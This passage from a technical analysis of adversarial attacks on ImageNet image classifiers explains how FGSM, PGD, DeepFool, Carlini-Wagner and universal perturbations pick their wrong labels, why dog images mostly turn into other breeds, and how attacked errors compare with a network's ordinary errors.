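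The canine contribution of 15.6% is well above the 10% estimated from the dog-breed experiment, mainly because that estimate assumed equal fooling rates and canines here were fooled more often than average. Canines make up 13.2% of the source images but 18.4% of the successful attacks. On average, about 21 of the 84 possible attacks on a canine image succeeded, compared with 15 for all images and 12 for birds. If canines had been as easy to fool as the average image, their contribution would have been 11.1%. Dogs probably need a smaller perturbation than most things to be mislabeled because there are so many similar breeds.

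On their conference poster, Ozbulak and colleagues describe the canine result as 84% of dog images turning into another breed. The canine row also includes wild canids, but leaving them out would change little. The row for domesticated animals, nearly all of them dogs, has a share of 83.9% and a contribution of 14.5%.

Mechanisms are at the other extreme, with only 45 of the 2,814 successful attacks on them ending at another mechanism, barely more than chance would give. WordNet groups these classes together because they are devices with working parts, but such devices need not look alike. Even so, 63.8% of the new labels were already among the classifier's top five for the clean image. A low within-group share is therefore no evidence that an attack has moved an image to a label the classifier had ranked low.

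### From 16% to 83% by widening the groups

The eight animal groups account for 87,173 within-group confusions, or 30.1% of all successful attacks. Slightly more than half of these are among canines. Adding five non-overlapping groups of objects (clothing, wheeled vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and musical instruments) raises the total to 35.0%. These groups contain 137 classes but add less than five percentage points, which suggests that animals account for most of the confusion among similar classes.

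Those totals depend heavily on how broadly the groups are defined. The next table starts with canines and moves up WordNet one wider group at a time.

| Group | Classes | Within-group share | Contribution | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 15.6% | 6.6 |
| Mammal | 218 | 85.8% | 26.4% | 3.9 |
| Vertebrate | 337 | 88.9% | 39.0% | 2.6 |
| Animal | 398 | 90.6% | 45.1% | 2.3 |
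| Organism | 410 | 90.0% | 45.9% | 2.2 |

As the groups widen, the share hardly changes because it is already high for canines. The contribution almost triples because each wider group includes more source images and counts more kinds of error as confusion between similar classes. In the organism group, for example, labelling a dog as a beetle counts.

Artifacts, the other large branch, have a share of 89.3%. If we treated "organism" and "artifact" as two groups of similar classes, 83.0% of all successful attacks would be within-group confusions. An assessor could make the attacks look harmless by reporting that figure, or serious by counting only canines and reporting 15.6%. Both figures would be correct, but readers need the list of groups to interpret them.

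Splitting groups has the opposite effect. The share is 67.1% for arthropods, but 56.9% for insects, 52.3% for arachnids and 46.9% for crustaceans. Replacing arthropods with these three groups lowers the contribution from 3.1% to 2.4%, mostly because a spider labelled as an insect no longer counts.

Of these totals, 30.1% is probably the most useful, since most people would consider members of a category like "bird" or "reptile" similar to each other. However, this grouping also counts an ostrich and a hummingbird as similar, though they look very different.

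### Differences between attacks and between networks

PGD and Carlini-Wagner gave similar results. The canine share was slightly higher for PGD, at 85.7% compared with 83.2% for Carlini-Wagner. PGD's contribution was lower, at 14.9% compared with 16.7%, because canines accounted for only 17.3% of its successes and 20.1% of Carlini-Wagner's. Either measure alone would therefore give a misleading comparison of how prone the two attacks are to confusing dogs.

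The network being fooled made more difference than the attack did.

| Network fooled | Canine share | Bird share | Organisms: new label in clean top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.7% | 71.1% | 86.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 80.2% | 65.3% | 75.4% |
| VGG-16 | 85.5% | 78.3% | 68.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.0% | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 83.3% | 70.8% |
| ViT-Base | 85.7% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Large | 88.4% | 63.6% | 62.0% |

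The bird share varies by 23 percentage points across the networks but by only about three between the two attacks. *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning* found a similar pattern with 16 untargeted attacks on four models and 1,000 images. Across the 64,000 adversarial images, the wrong label depended more on the model under attack than on the choice of attack. However, all 16 attacks used gradients, and both attacks in the transfer study aimed at random targets. Attacks with more varied aims could differ by much more.

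The results for the two transformers also show why a top-5 test and a group test can disagree about dogs. When an attack fooled ViT-Base on a canine, the new label was in the clean top five 64.0% of the time, but it was a canine 85.7% of the time. So in at least a fifth of cases, the new label was a canine from outside the clean top five. A top-5 test alone would count those cases as substantial moves.

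### What the chance level assumes

Dividing by $(g-1)/999$ treats every wrong label as equally likely, but some attacks strongly favour a few labels. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that filters the image, replacing each pixel with a weighted mixture of its neighbours. With a mild 5 × 5 filter, 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet classifier produced the label "window screen", compared with the 0.1% expected if all wrong labels were equally likely. A stronger filter produced "swing" in 20.1% of successful attacks and "mountain bike" in 10.4%.

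An attack like this can produce a high or low ratio for reasons unrelated to similarity. WordNet places window screens among the protective coverings, a group of 27 classes with a chance level of 2.6%. If the filter sent 39.1% of all images to "window screen" regardless of what they showed, attacks on the other protective coverings would have a ratio of at least 15 because that label is in their group. Dogs would have a low ratio because it is outside theirs.

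A better comparison is how often attacks on images from outside the group end inside it. If 39% of dogs and 39% of lampshades become window screens, the excess disappears. The published counts for the transfer study do not show which group each escaping image entered, but they do give a limit for the two large branches, organisms and artifacts. Only 10.7% of the successful attacks on artifacts left the artifacts, so at most 10.7% can have ended at an organism, compared with 90.0% of those on organisms. Attacks on organisms were therefore at least eight times as likely to end at an organism as attacks on artifacts were, although the 90.0% is only 2.2 times the rate expected by chance. A few favourite labels therefore do not explain the concentration in the transfer study, at least at the level of the large branches.

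### How far the transfer figures generalise

PGD's bound of 38/255 is large, and weaker attacks could give different results. But many of the perturbations may have been smaller than the bound, because the researchers checked the other networks as the attack progressed and kept the smallest perturbation that changed the label. Stopping at the first change probably matters more than the bound. As a perturbation grows, the first wrong class to score higher than the correct one will often be a class that already scored nearly as high. Stopping there favours confusions between similar classes, and some of the images might have ended up in a different group if the attack had continued.

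The choice of images also affects the results, because every image had to be easy enough for AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the weakest of the seven networks, to classify correctly. The remaining images are presumably clear, typical photographs, and an ambiguous picture of a husky might be misclassified as an Eskimo dog even more readily. Of the 50 validation images in each class, the filter kept about 33 for the average bird class, 19 for the average canine class and 10 for the average weapon class. Birds therefore make up 5.9% of the classes but 10.2% of the images. With equal numbers of images per class, their contribution would be roughly 3% instead of 5.5%. The within-group shares depend less on these numbers, since both the numerator and the denominator grow with the number of bird images.

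The 289,244 successes are also far from independent. They come from 19,025 photographs, and a single photograph can count up to 84 times, once for each combination of network pair and attack. The 53,294 canine successes come from at most 2,502 photographs, which is still a large sample. For small groups, the totals make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 13.5% share for beverages, for example, is based on 1,226 attacks on at most 40 photographs.

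Easily fooled networks also count for more, because they contribute more successful attacks. SqueezeNet accounts for 28% of the successful attacks on organisms, and ViT-Large for 6%. Weighting all seven networks equally would change the canine share only from 84.6% to 85.7%, and the bird share from 71.4% to 71.2%.

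## How the attack's objective determines the wrong label

In the transfer study, PGD and Carlini-Wagner changed one dog label to another about equally often, but the researchers had given both attacks random targets. Attacks differ much more when each uses its usual objective, the quantity it raises or lowers by changing the image. Some objectives specify the wrong class in advance; when they don't, the classifier's scores for the clean image largely determine which wrong label appears.

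### A classifier with three classes

A tiny linear classifier shows the differences. It has the same invented weight vectors as before, (3, 4) for the husky, (4, 3) for the Eskimo dog and (4, −3) for the container ship, but they now directly multiply a picture of just two numbers. For the picture (1, 1.2), the husky's logit is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1.2 = 7.8, the Eskimo dog's is 7.6 and the ship's is 0.4. Softmax turns these into about 55%, 45% and 0.03%, so the classifier outputs "husky".

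### FGSM and PGD: raising the loss on the true class

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It moves every number in the image by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss on the true class $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the attack's power to the number of inputs. Suppose the gap between two logits depends linearly on the 150,528 numbers in an image, with an average absolute weight of 0.0001. Changing each number by 1 in the right direction then shifts the gap by about 15, far more than the gap of 0.5 between the husky and the Eskimo dog in the first example of this kind.

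The formula for FGSM mentions no wrong class. The wrong classes come in through the gradient, which for the cross-entropy loss works out as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each term points in the direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the true class's, and its weight is the probability $p_j$ that the classifier currently gives that wrong class. In the three-class example, the Eskimo dog term has about 1,300 times the weight of the ship term. On ImageNet, a husky's most probable wrong classes are mostly other dogs, so an attack that only tries to lower the "husky" score mostly raises the scores of other dogs.

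In the example, the gradient's signs are (+, −). With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the picture becomes (1.5, 0.7), and the logits are 7.3 for the husky, 8.1 for the Eskimo dog and 3.9 for the ship, so the new label is "Eskimo dog". Each unit of $\epsilon$ raises the Eskimo dog's logit by 1 and the ship's by 7, so the ship's logit overtakes the Eskimo dog's once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1.2. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, FGSM changes the label from husky to ship, although the ship's logit hardly affected the gradient. A large single step can therefore overshoot the similar classes and end in an unrelated one.

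In their basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones. They changed each pixel value by 1 per step, recalculated the gradient, and clipped the result to keep every value within $\epsilon$ of its original. With $\epsilon = 16$, this takes 20 steps. Madry and colleagues proposed a similar method, PGD, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), Madry and colleagues used 7 to 100 steps and found that runs from different random starting points near an image ended at similar maxima of the loss. But the loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so two runs can reach the same loss with different wrong labels.

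Recalculating the gradient probably favours similar classes. The weights $p_j$ change as the image changes, and a wrong class that takes the lead soon has almost all the weight. If "Eskimo dog" is 5 logits ahead of every other wrong class, each of the others has less than 1% of the weight of "Eskimo dog", and the remaining steps mostly strengthen "Eskimo dog". PGD can thus make a classifier very confident in the wrong breed while moving the image only towards dogs. This isn't guaranteed, since a step that raises one class can raise others even more, as happened with the ship.

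### DeepFool: crossing the nearest boundary

FGSM and PGD use up their allowance of change whether or not the label has already flipped. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change that flips it. Between the true class and every other class lies a boundary where the two logits are equal. For a linear classifier, the nearest boundary belongs to the class

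$$\hat{l} = \underset{k \neq y}{\arg\min}\; \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\lVert w_k - w_y \rVert_2}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes as the picture moves straight towards the boundary. The table applies the formula to the picture above and to another husky at (−1, 1), whose logits are 1 for the husky, −1 for the Eskimo dog and −7 for the ship.

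| Picture | Wrong class | Gap to husky | Distance between weight vectors | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | Eskimo dog | 0.2 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| (1, 1.2) | Container ship | 7.4 | 7.07 | 1.05 |
| (−1, 1) | Eskimo dog | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (−1, 1) | Container ship | 8 | 7.07 | 1.13 |

For the first picture, DeepFool changes the label to the runner-up, "Eskimo dog". The required change is (0.1, −0.1), which makes the husky and Eskimo dog scores tie at 7.7. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the change by 1.02 to get just past the tie.

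For the second picture, DeepFool picks the ship, although the Eskimo dog is still the runner-up. The ship's gap closes five times as fast as the Eskimo dog's, so the ship's boundary is nearer whenever its gap is less than five times the Eskimo dog's. Similar weight vectors tend to keep the gap small, which brings the boundary closer, but they also make the gap close more slowly, which pushes the boundary away. The runner-up is usually the nearest class only because its gap is usually much smaller than the other classes' gaps.

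DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The method is greedy and may miss the smallest possible change. On ImageNet, the average length of its perturbations was still only 0.27% of the image's length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The figures for FGSM were 3.5% and 4.7%, with $\epsilon$ just large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of the images.

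Two attacks can produce the same wrong label even when one perturbs the image less than the other. In the DeepFool paper's opening example, both attacks change the label from whale to turtle.

### Carlini-Wagner: a small change that reaches a target

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also look for a small change, but towards a target class $t$ that the attacker names. Their attack minimises

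$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where the logits are those of the attacked image. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit catches up with the highest of the others, and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the terms, and a search finds the smallest $c$ for which the attack still works. Carlini and Wagner normally set $\kappa$ to 0, so a bare win is enough.

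For the husky at (1, 1.2), the smallest change that reaches "Eskimo dog" has length 0.14. Reaching "container ship" takes a change of length 1.2, because the ship's score has to exceed the Eskimo dog's as well as the husky's. The choice of target therefore determines both the wrong label and how large the change must be. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target (the average case), the easiest target (the best case) and the hardest target (the worst case). On MNIST, with one of their best objectives, the average changes had lengths of 3.47, 1.94 and 6.03 respectively.

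Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate way of trying every target class and keeping the result closest to the original image. They call the full search the "best case", and its label will tend to be a similar class for the same reason as DeepFool's. On ImageNet, they saved time by trying only 100 random targets per image. For a husky, about 12 of those would be other dogs. For an airliner, the sample would include at least one of the other three aircraft classes only about 27% of the time, so this sampling would undercount within-group confusions for small groups.

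Raising $\kappa$ makes the model more confident in the wrong label but does not by itself lead to a more distant class. With "Eskimo dog" as the target and $\kappa = 1$, the example needs a change of length 0.85, six times as long as before, and the label is still "Eskimo dog".

### The least-likely-class attack

Kurakin and colleagues' targeted attack takes the class $y_{LL}$ with the lowest probability on the clean image and lowers the loss on it step by step:

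$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{x_n - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_n, y_{LL})\big)\big\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping is the same as in the basic iterative method. A successful attack might change the label from a dog to an airplane. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the picture can stop before it reaches the target class. In the three-class example, the target is the ship, and the steps happen to go in the same direction as FGSM's, since a picture made of two numbers allows only a few combinations of signs. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the picture again stops at (1.5, 0.7), where the label is "Eskimo dog". The targeted attack has therefore failed, but it has caused a within-group confusion, which would count as success for an untargeted attack.

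Something similar probably happened in the transfer study. The attack seems to have changed the canine images enough to stop them being classified as the correct breed, but not enough to get them classified as their randomly chosen targets.

### Universal perturbations and dominant labels

The attacks described so far calculate a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built a single pattern $v$ that fools a classifier on most images. Their algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current $v$ fails to change an image's label, DeepFool calculates the smallest addition that would change it. The algorithm adds this to $v$ and, if necessary, shrinks $v$ back to the permitted size. It makes several passes, until $v$ fools the classifier on the desired share of the set.

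Patterns computed from 10,000 training images, which altered each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, changed the predicted label for between 77.8% and 93.7% of ImageNet's validation images, depending on the network. The figure for GoogLeNet was 78.9%. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

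The new labels were heavily concentrated, although the algorithm was not designed to favour any label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the attack. The graph had separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to a single label. The researchers called these labels dominant and suggested that they occupy large regions in the space of possible images.

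According to Mopuri and colleagues, the labels GoogLeNet assigns to all 50,000 validation images after the attack cover only 17% of the classes, or about 170. This figure probably counts only labels that changed, because at a fooling rate of 79%, some 10,500 images would keep their labels, and 170 classes have only 8,500 validation images between them. The percentage doesn't show how evenly the images are spread over the 170 labels.

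The algorithm that finds universal patterns is made of DeepFool steps, but it produces very different labels from DeepFool's, partly because its changes to the image are larger. One universal pattern for CaffeNet had a length of 2,000, which is 4% of the average image's length and about fifteen times DeepFool's average for the same network. A change that large can move an image well past its nearest boundary.

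The sum also keeps what the individual steps share. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions in which images lie closest to a boundary and found that a small set of directions accounts for much of the variation among them. A random perturbation of length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels, compared with nearly 38% for a random combination of the 100 most important directions and 85% for the universal pattern. Directions that separate one breed from another are useful for few images, so they presumably contribute less to the final pattern than directions that matter for many classes.

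Two later papers suggest that networks process the pattern as if it were an object. *FG-UAP* (2022) describes a universal attack after which images most often receive the label that the network gives the pattern alone. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) studied universal patterns designed to produce a chosen label and found that they raise the network's confidence in its prediction at earlier layers. It attributes this to the pattern's features overriding those of the image.

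### Why many dogs still become dogs

A universal attack adds the same pattern to every photograph, but the wrong label still depends on the photograph. This is because the pattern changes the photograph's original logits without completely overriding them. Mopuri and colleagues' dog experiment shows this, since universal attacks also turned dogs into other breeds.

In the three-class example, the pattern (0.3, −0.3) lowers the husky's logit by 0.3, raises the Eskimo dog's by 0.3 and raises the ship's by 2.1. The ship's logit rises the most, but the resulting label also depends on the image's original logits. For the husky at (1, 1.2), the new logits are 7.5, 7.9 and 2.5, in the same order. The label is "Eskimo dog" because the ship's logit started too far below the other two. A fainter husky at (0.1, 0.2) starts with logits of 1.1, 1.0 and −0.2. The same pattern changes them to 0.8, 1.3 and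 1.9, so the label is "ship".

In a deep network the shifts vary from image to image, but the principle should roughly hold. Other breeds already have high logits on a photograph of a dog, so the pattern can make one of them the top prediction with a much smaller shift than an unrelated class would need.

Some of the dominant labels may also be dogs. If the 170 labels were a random selection of ImageNet's classes, about 20 would be dog breeds. The label graph could also easily hide confusion among breeds, since each class has only one arrow. If 60% of the huskies went to a dominant label and 40% to other sled dogs, the graph would show only the 60%.

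*Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) is a small study that used a similar graph for VOC2012, with each arrow weighted by the number of images. A few labels were dominant, but there were also strong links between labels of the same category, such as cat and dog.

Classes also differ in how easily a universal perturbation changes their label. For VGG-16, *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an average fooling rate of 46% on ImageNet, with 77 classes below 20% and 37 above 80%. A group of classes can therefore account for a large or small share of the fooled images under such an attack for reasons unrelated to which wrong labels its images receive.

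### Seven attacks on four networks

Mopuri and colleagues tested these differences on CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, using 10,000 images that the networks classified correctly. They used seven attacks: FGSM, its iterative least-likely-class version, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (UAP), and a universal perturbation that needs no images (GD-UAP). GD-UAP searches for a pattern that produces strong activations throughout the network by itself. The perturbation bound was 10 for all attacks except DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which have no fixed bound.

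Their first new measure, the fooling rate at rank K, tracks how far the original label falls:

$$\text{FR@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{rank of } \hat{y}(x_i) \text{ after the attack} > K\big]$$

FR@K is the share of images whose original label an attack pushes out of the top $K$ predictions, so at $K = 1$ it is the ordinary fooling rate. If an attack pushes the original label "husky" down to fourth place, it succeeds at $K = 1$, 2 and 3 and fails from $K = 4$ on. Mopuri and colleagues calculated FR@K for seven values of $K$ from 1 to 100 and summarised each curve by the area under it. A larger area means that the attack pushes the original label further down, or pushes it down on more images.

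| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Least-likely class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| UAP | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool has a very high ordinary fooling rate, so its tiny area means that the original label drops only slightly in the ranking. In almost every case, the first and second labels swapped places, and across all 10,000 images the original label never fell below third. The exceptions may occur because the nearest boundary sometimes belongs to a class other than the runner-up, as in the three-class example.

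PGD has the largest area on every network because it keeps lowering the true class after the label has changed. This is compatible with its tendency to change one dog label to another. Even FR@100 can't show that a husky is no longer classified as a dog, since the 117 other dog classes could all rank above it. The measure shows how thoroughly an attack removes the evidence for the original class, but not which classes replace it.

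The area also depends on how often an attack succeeds and how far it demotes the label when it does. FR@K cannot exceed the ordinary fooling rate, so an attack that rarely succeeds has a small area even if each success demotes the label drastically. FGSM's area falls from 0.70 on CaffeNet to 0.19 on ResNet-152, which could mean that it succeeds less often, demotes the label less when it succeeds, or both. Dividing each FR@K by the fooling rate would separate the two effects.

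### How far away the new labels are

The other two measures are based on the new label itself. QI-Wup is the share of attacked images whose old and new labels have a Wu-Palmer similarity below 0.7, and QI-Vis is the share whose labels have a weight similarity below 0.1. QI stands for "quantized inverse", because each image scores 1 if the labels are dissimilar and 0 if they are similar. An unchanged label also scores 0, so these measures, like the area, combine how often an attack succeeds with how large a change it causes.

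Mopuri and colleagues published the results as charts, which show the order of the attacks more clearly than their exact values. On QI-Wup, the two universal attacks consistently did strong semantic damage compared with the attacks that adapt to each image. Of these image-specific attacks, the least-likely-class attack did the most damage, as one would expect from its target. PGD and FGSM also scored fairly high, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner generally scored lowest. On QI-Vis, the universal attacks also scored high, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner scored well below FGSM and PGD.

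PGD's high semantic damage is consistent with its record on dogs because most ImageNet classes have far fewer close relatives than a dog breed has. When PGD lowers the probability of "mixing bowl", few other bowl classes can replace it, and the next most probable classes may be quite unlike a bowl in meaning. The average damage over all classes can therefore be high even if nearly all dog images are still classified as dogs.

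The fooling rate is most clearly misleading for FGSM. Mopuri and colleagues note that FGSM fools models less often than other attacks do, but that its wrong labels are comparatively far in meaning from the correct ones. FGSM takes one large step along a gradient that is accurate only near the clean image, so it may well overshoot the nearest classes, as it did in the example with $\epsilon = 1.5$.

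The networks are harder to rank. ResNet-152 had the lowest QI-Wup and the highest QI-Vis, so it looks either the most or the least robust, depending on the measure. This may be partly because Mopuri and colleagues applied the threshold of 0.1, which suits GoogLeNet, to similarities taken from each network. If ResNet-152's weight vectors are generally less alike than GoogLeNet's, more of its errors will count as visually distant even when both networks confuse the same labels.

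The Carlini-Wagner results depend on the settings. The variant in the main comparison was meant to make the original label the least likely, but that label usually ended up just behind the new one. The researchers liken this to the best case in Carlini and Wagner's paper. They chose a variant whose average perturbation was about as large as those of the other attacks. They describe a stronger version in a supplement.

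A higher learning rate, which sets how far each optimisation step moves, also increased the Carlini-Wagner attack's effect on all three measures, but rates above 0.1 visibly distorted the images. The area of 0.02 therefore describes only one configuration of the attack, and a distant target or a larger perturbation could produce a very different score. DeepFool's result is less sensitive to settings because the method is designed to stop at the nearest boundary.

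All four networks are convolutional and date from 2015 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for vision transformers or models like CLIP. The gradient formula for FGSM and PGD applies to any classifier trained with softmax and cross-entropy, but which wrong classes have the highest probability depends on the model. The two transformers in the transfer study still classified most adversarial images of canines as canines.

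### Shared beaks and shared water

The objective explains why an attack ends at a class that already scores well, but not why related classes score well. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) looks for the reason in the parts of the image that a network relies on. It applies PGD to four photographs of the black-footed albatross from CUB-200, a dataset of bird species.

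One of the networks produces a map of the regions that count most towards each class. Under attack, this network labelled all four birds as the Laysan albatross, a close relative. In clean photographs, the beak was the most important region for both species, and the two beaks look alike. The same features therefore support both labels, so a small change is enough to switch the network from one to the other.

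The other network, ProtoPNet, compares regions of a picture with prototypes, typical pieces of each class that it learned in training. Its wrong labels varied. In one photograph the beak again caused the error, and in another the network matched the bird's wing to a prototype of a beak. In the remaining two it relied on a background prototype, such as water, that many of the classes share. Similar surroundings can therefore make a network confuse related species even when the animals' own features play little part.

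After the attack, the first network labeled all four photographs as another species of albatross. This is more informative than the labels all being birds, since every class in CUB-200 is a bird. But the evidence is thin, because the four photographs show a single species and Nakka and Salzmann do not count the post-attack labels for the rest of the dataset.

They tested the idea indirectly by training networks to keep the important features of different species apart, which should make the attack harder if shared features make it easy. Under PGD with a bound of 8/255, the accuracy of the first network (with a VGG-16 base) rose from 11.7% to 21.8%, and ProtoPNet's rose from 0% to 30.1%.

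The gains only partly support the explanation, because the training had several components. Pushing the features of different species apart, without also pulling each species' own features together, left both networks at 0% accuracy under attack. Pulling them together without pushing species apart gave 19.3% and 18.7%, and the best results needed both. How tightly a species' features cluster seems to matter at least as much as how far they are from the features of related species.

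## Comparing attacked errors with ordinary errors

Classifiers confuse similar classes even without an attack. For example, a network might mistake 85% of the canines it misclassifies in ordinary photographs for other canines. If 85% of the canines it misclassifies under attack are also labeled as other canines, the attack has made errors more frequent without changing their kind. Interpreting the share of attacked errors that stay within a group therefore requires the same share for the network's errors on clean images.

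### Building the comparison

A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell counts the images of one class that received a particular label, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal. The comparison uses two of these matrices. The first covers the network's predictions on all the clean images, and its off-diagonal cells count the ordinary errors. The second covers only the images the network classified correctly before the attack, and its off-diagonal cells count the successful attacks.

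For ImageNet, each table has 999,000 off-diagonal cells and very little to put in them. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of the 50,000 validation images correctly, according to Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, which leaves about 12,000 errors. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined a much stronger network and counted 481 confusions. Most pairs of classes came up only once or twice, and the most common pairs, such as the American chameleon and the green lizard, came up five times. Comparing single cells would mostly compare noise, so it is better to add the cells up by group. For the attacked images, this gives the within-group share, $a_G$. The same share for clean errors is

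$$c_G = \frac{\text{clean errors from } G \text{ that end in } G}{\text{clean errors from } G}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical network misclassifies 1,500 of the 6,500 validation images of canines, 1,350 of them as other canines, so $c_G$ is 90%. An attack then succeeds on 4,500 of the remaining 5,000, and 3,800 of those images are misclassified as other canines, so $a_G$ is 84%. The attack causes almost three times as many confusions between canines as the network made on its own, but these make up a smaller share of its errors.

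The two shares come from different photographs, because clean errors occur on images the network found hard and the attack starts from images it got right. Hard images may be cluttered or ambiguous, so a gap between $c_G$ and $a_G$ may have nothing to do with the attack. To check, the assessor can take the images used for the attack, note the class that ranked second on each clean image, and calculate how often it belongs to the group. This gives the share we would expect if the network had only just failed on those images. (The 71.1% top-5 result from the transfer study is a looser test of the same kind.)

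Both shares should also come from the same network. On clean ImageNet images, Liang and Davis found that vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet make more highly severe mistakes than CLIP does. Comparing an attack on such a transformer with a baseline measured on CLIP could therefore make it look as if the attack had spread the errors to less similar classes.

### Ten superclasses and 253 classes

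Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, reduced ImageNet to 253 classes in ten superclasses, including 116 classes of dog, 52 of bird and 7 of truck. They trained one ResNet-18 to predict only the superclass and another to predict the exact class. The superclass network was right 96.52% of the time and the exact-class network 71.18%. They concluded from this gap that most errors are confusions between classes in the same superclass.

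The conclusion is plausible, but the published error rates can't establish what share of errors stay within a superclass, because they come from two networks with different tasks. The exact-class network gets 28.82% of pictures wrong. The superclass network, which was trained to distinguish dogs from cats but not one breed from another, gets 3.48% wrong. Subtracting the second rate from the first would put 25.34% of answers, or 88% of all errors, within a superclass. However, the exact-class network may cross a superclass boundary on a picture that the superclass network gets right. If it got about 29 pictures in 100 wrong and assigned 10 of those to another superclass, the within-superclass share would be 19/29, or 66%, with both published accuracies unchanged.

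Even the 3.48% is uncertain. The superclass network's published confusion matrix gives an accuracy of 95.7% when every test image counts equally, and the same subtraction with that figure gives 85%.

Wen and colleagues also trained ten specialist networks, one per superclass, and classified each test image with the specialist for its correct superclass. The specialists' accuracy averaged 75.07%, and all their errors are within a superclass by construction. The share of the exact-class network's errors that stay within a superclass can be found by looking up the superclass of each wrong label. Dividing the specialists' 24.93% error rate by the exact-class network's 28.82% would not give this share, because a dog that the exact-class network labels a cat may still get the wrong breed from a specialist that cannot choose cats.

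The result would still apply only to the reduced list. Dogs make up 116 of its 253 classes, so a wrong label chosen at random for a dog image is another dog class 46% of the time, compared with about 12% on the full list. The reduced list also leaves out many classes that a dog might be mistaken for, such as wolves and foxes.

An error that crosses a superclass boundary can still be between classes that look alike. The superclass network labelled 17.7% of trucks as cars and 8.4% of cars as trucks, and these confusions make up about a fifth of all its errors. It mixed up living things and vehicles on only about 60 of the 12,650 test images.

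### Clean errors on the full list of classes

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) avoids the problem of two networks. The researchers built confusion matrices for several publicly available networks on clean images and reordered the rows and columns by similarity. They consistently found two large blocks, one of natural objects such as plants and animals and one of artifacts, which together contained more than 98% of the errors.

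The most comparable figures for attacks come from the transfer study by Ozbulak and colleagues. After successful attacks, 90.0% of organism images were still classified as organisms, and 89.3% of artifact images as artifacts. Attacked errors therefore look less concentrated than ordinary ones. The groups do not match exactly, since 68 ImageNet classes are neither organisms nor artifacts and some of them may belong to the block of natural objects. But this mismatch would explain the gap only if about four fifths of the organism images that were no longer classified as organisms ended up in those few classes. More likely, the attacks' random targets pulled some images towards the other branch. The networks also differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

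For narrower groups, the best baseline comes from *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* by Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024). They grouped the classes by hand into 161 superclasses, each containing classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. The superclasses have between 2 and 31 members, with a median of 4, and 74 classes belong to none. They then categorized the errors that 962 networks made on unattacked images. After they removed errors due to faulty labels, confusions within a superclass accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on organisms and up to 50% of those on artifacts.

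In the transfer study, 71.9% of the successful attacks that started in one of the eight animal groups stayed in the same group. Those groups are much wider than the superclasses, which have at most 31 members each, so the 118 dog classes must be spread over at least four superclasses. A network's ordinary errors on organisms can therefore be more concentrated among similar classes than those attacks were. But the 88% is the maximum over 962 networks, and Peychev and colleagues found that a larger proportion of errors are severe in less accurate networks. AlexNet's figure, for example, might be well below 88%.

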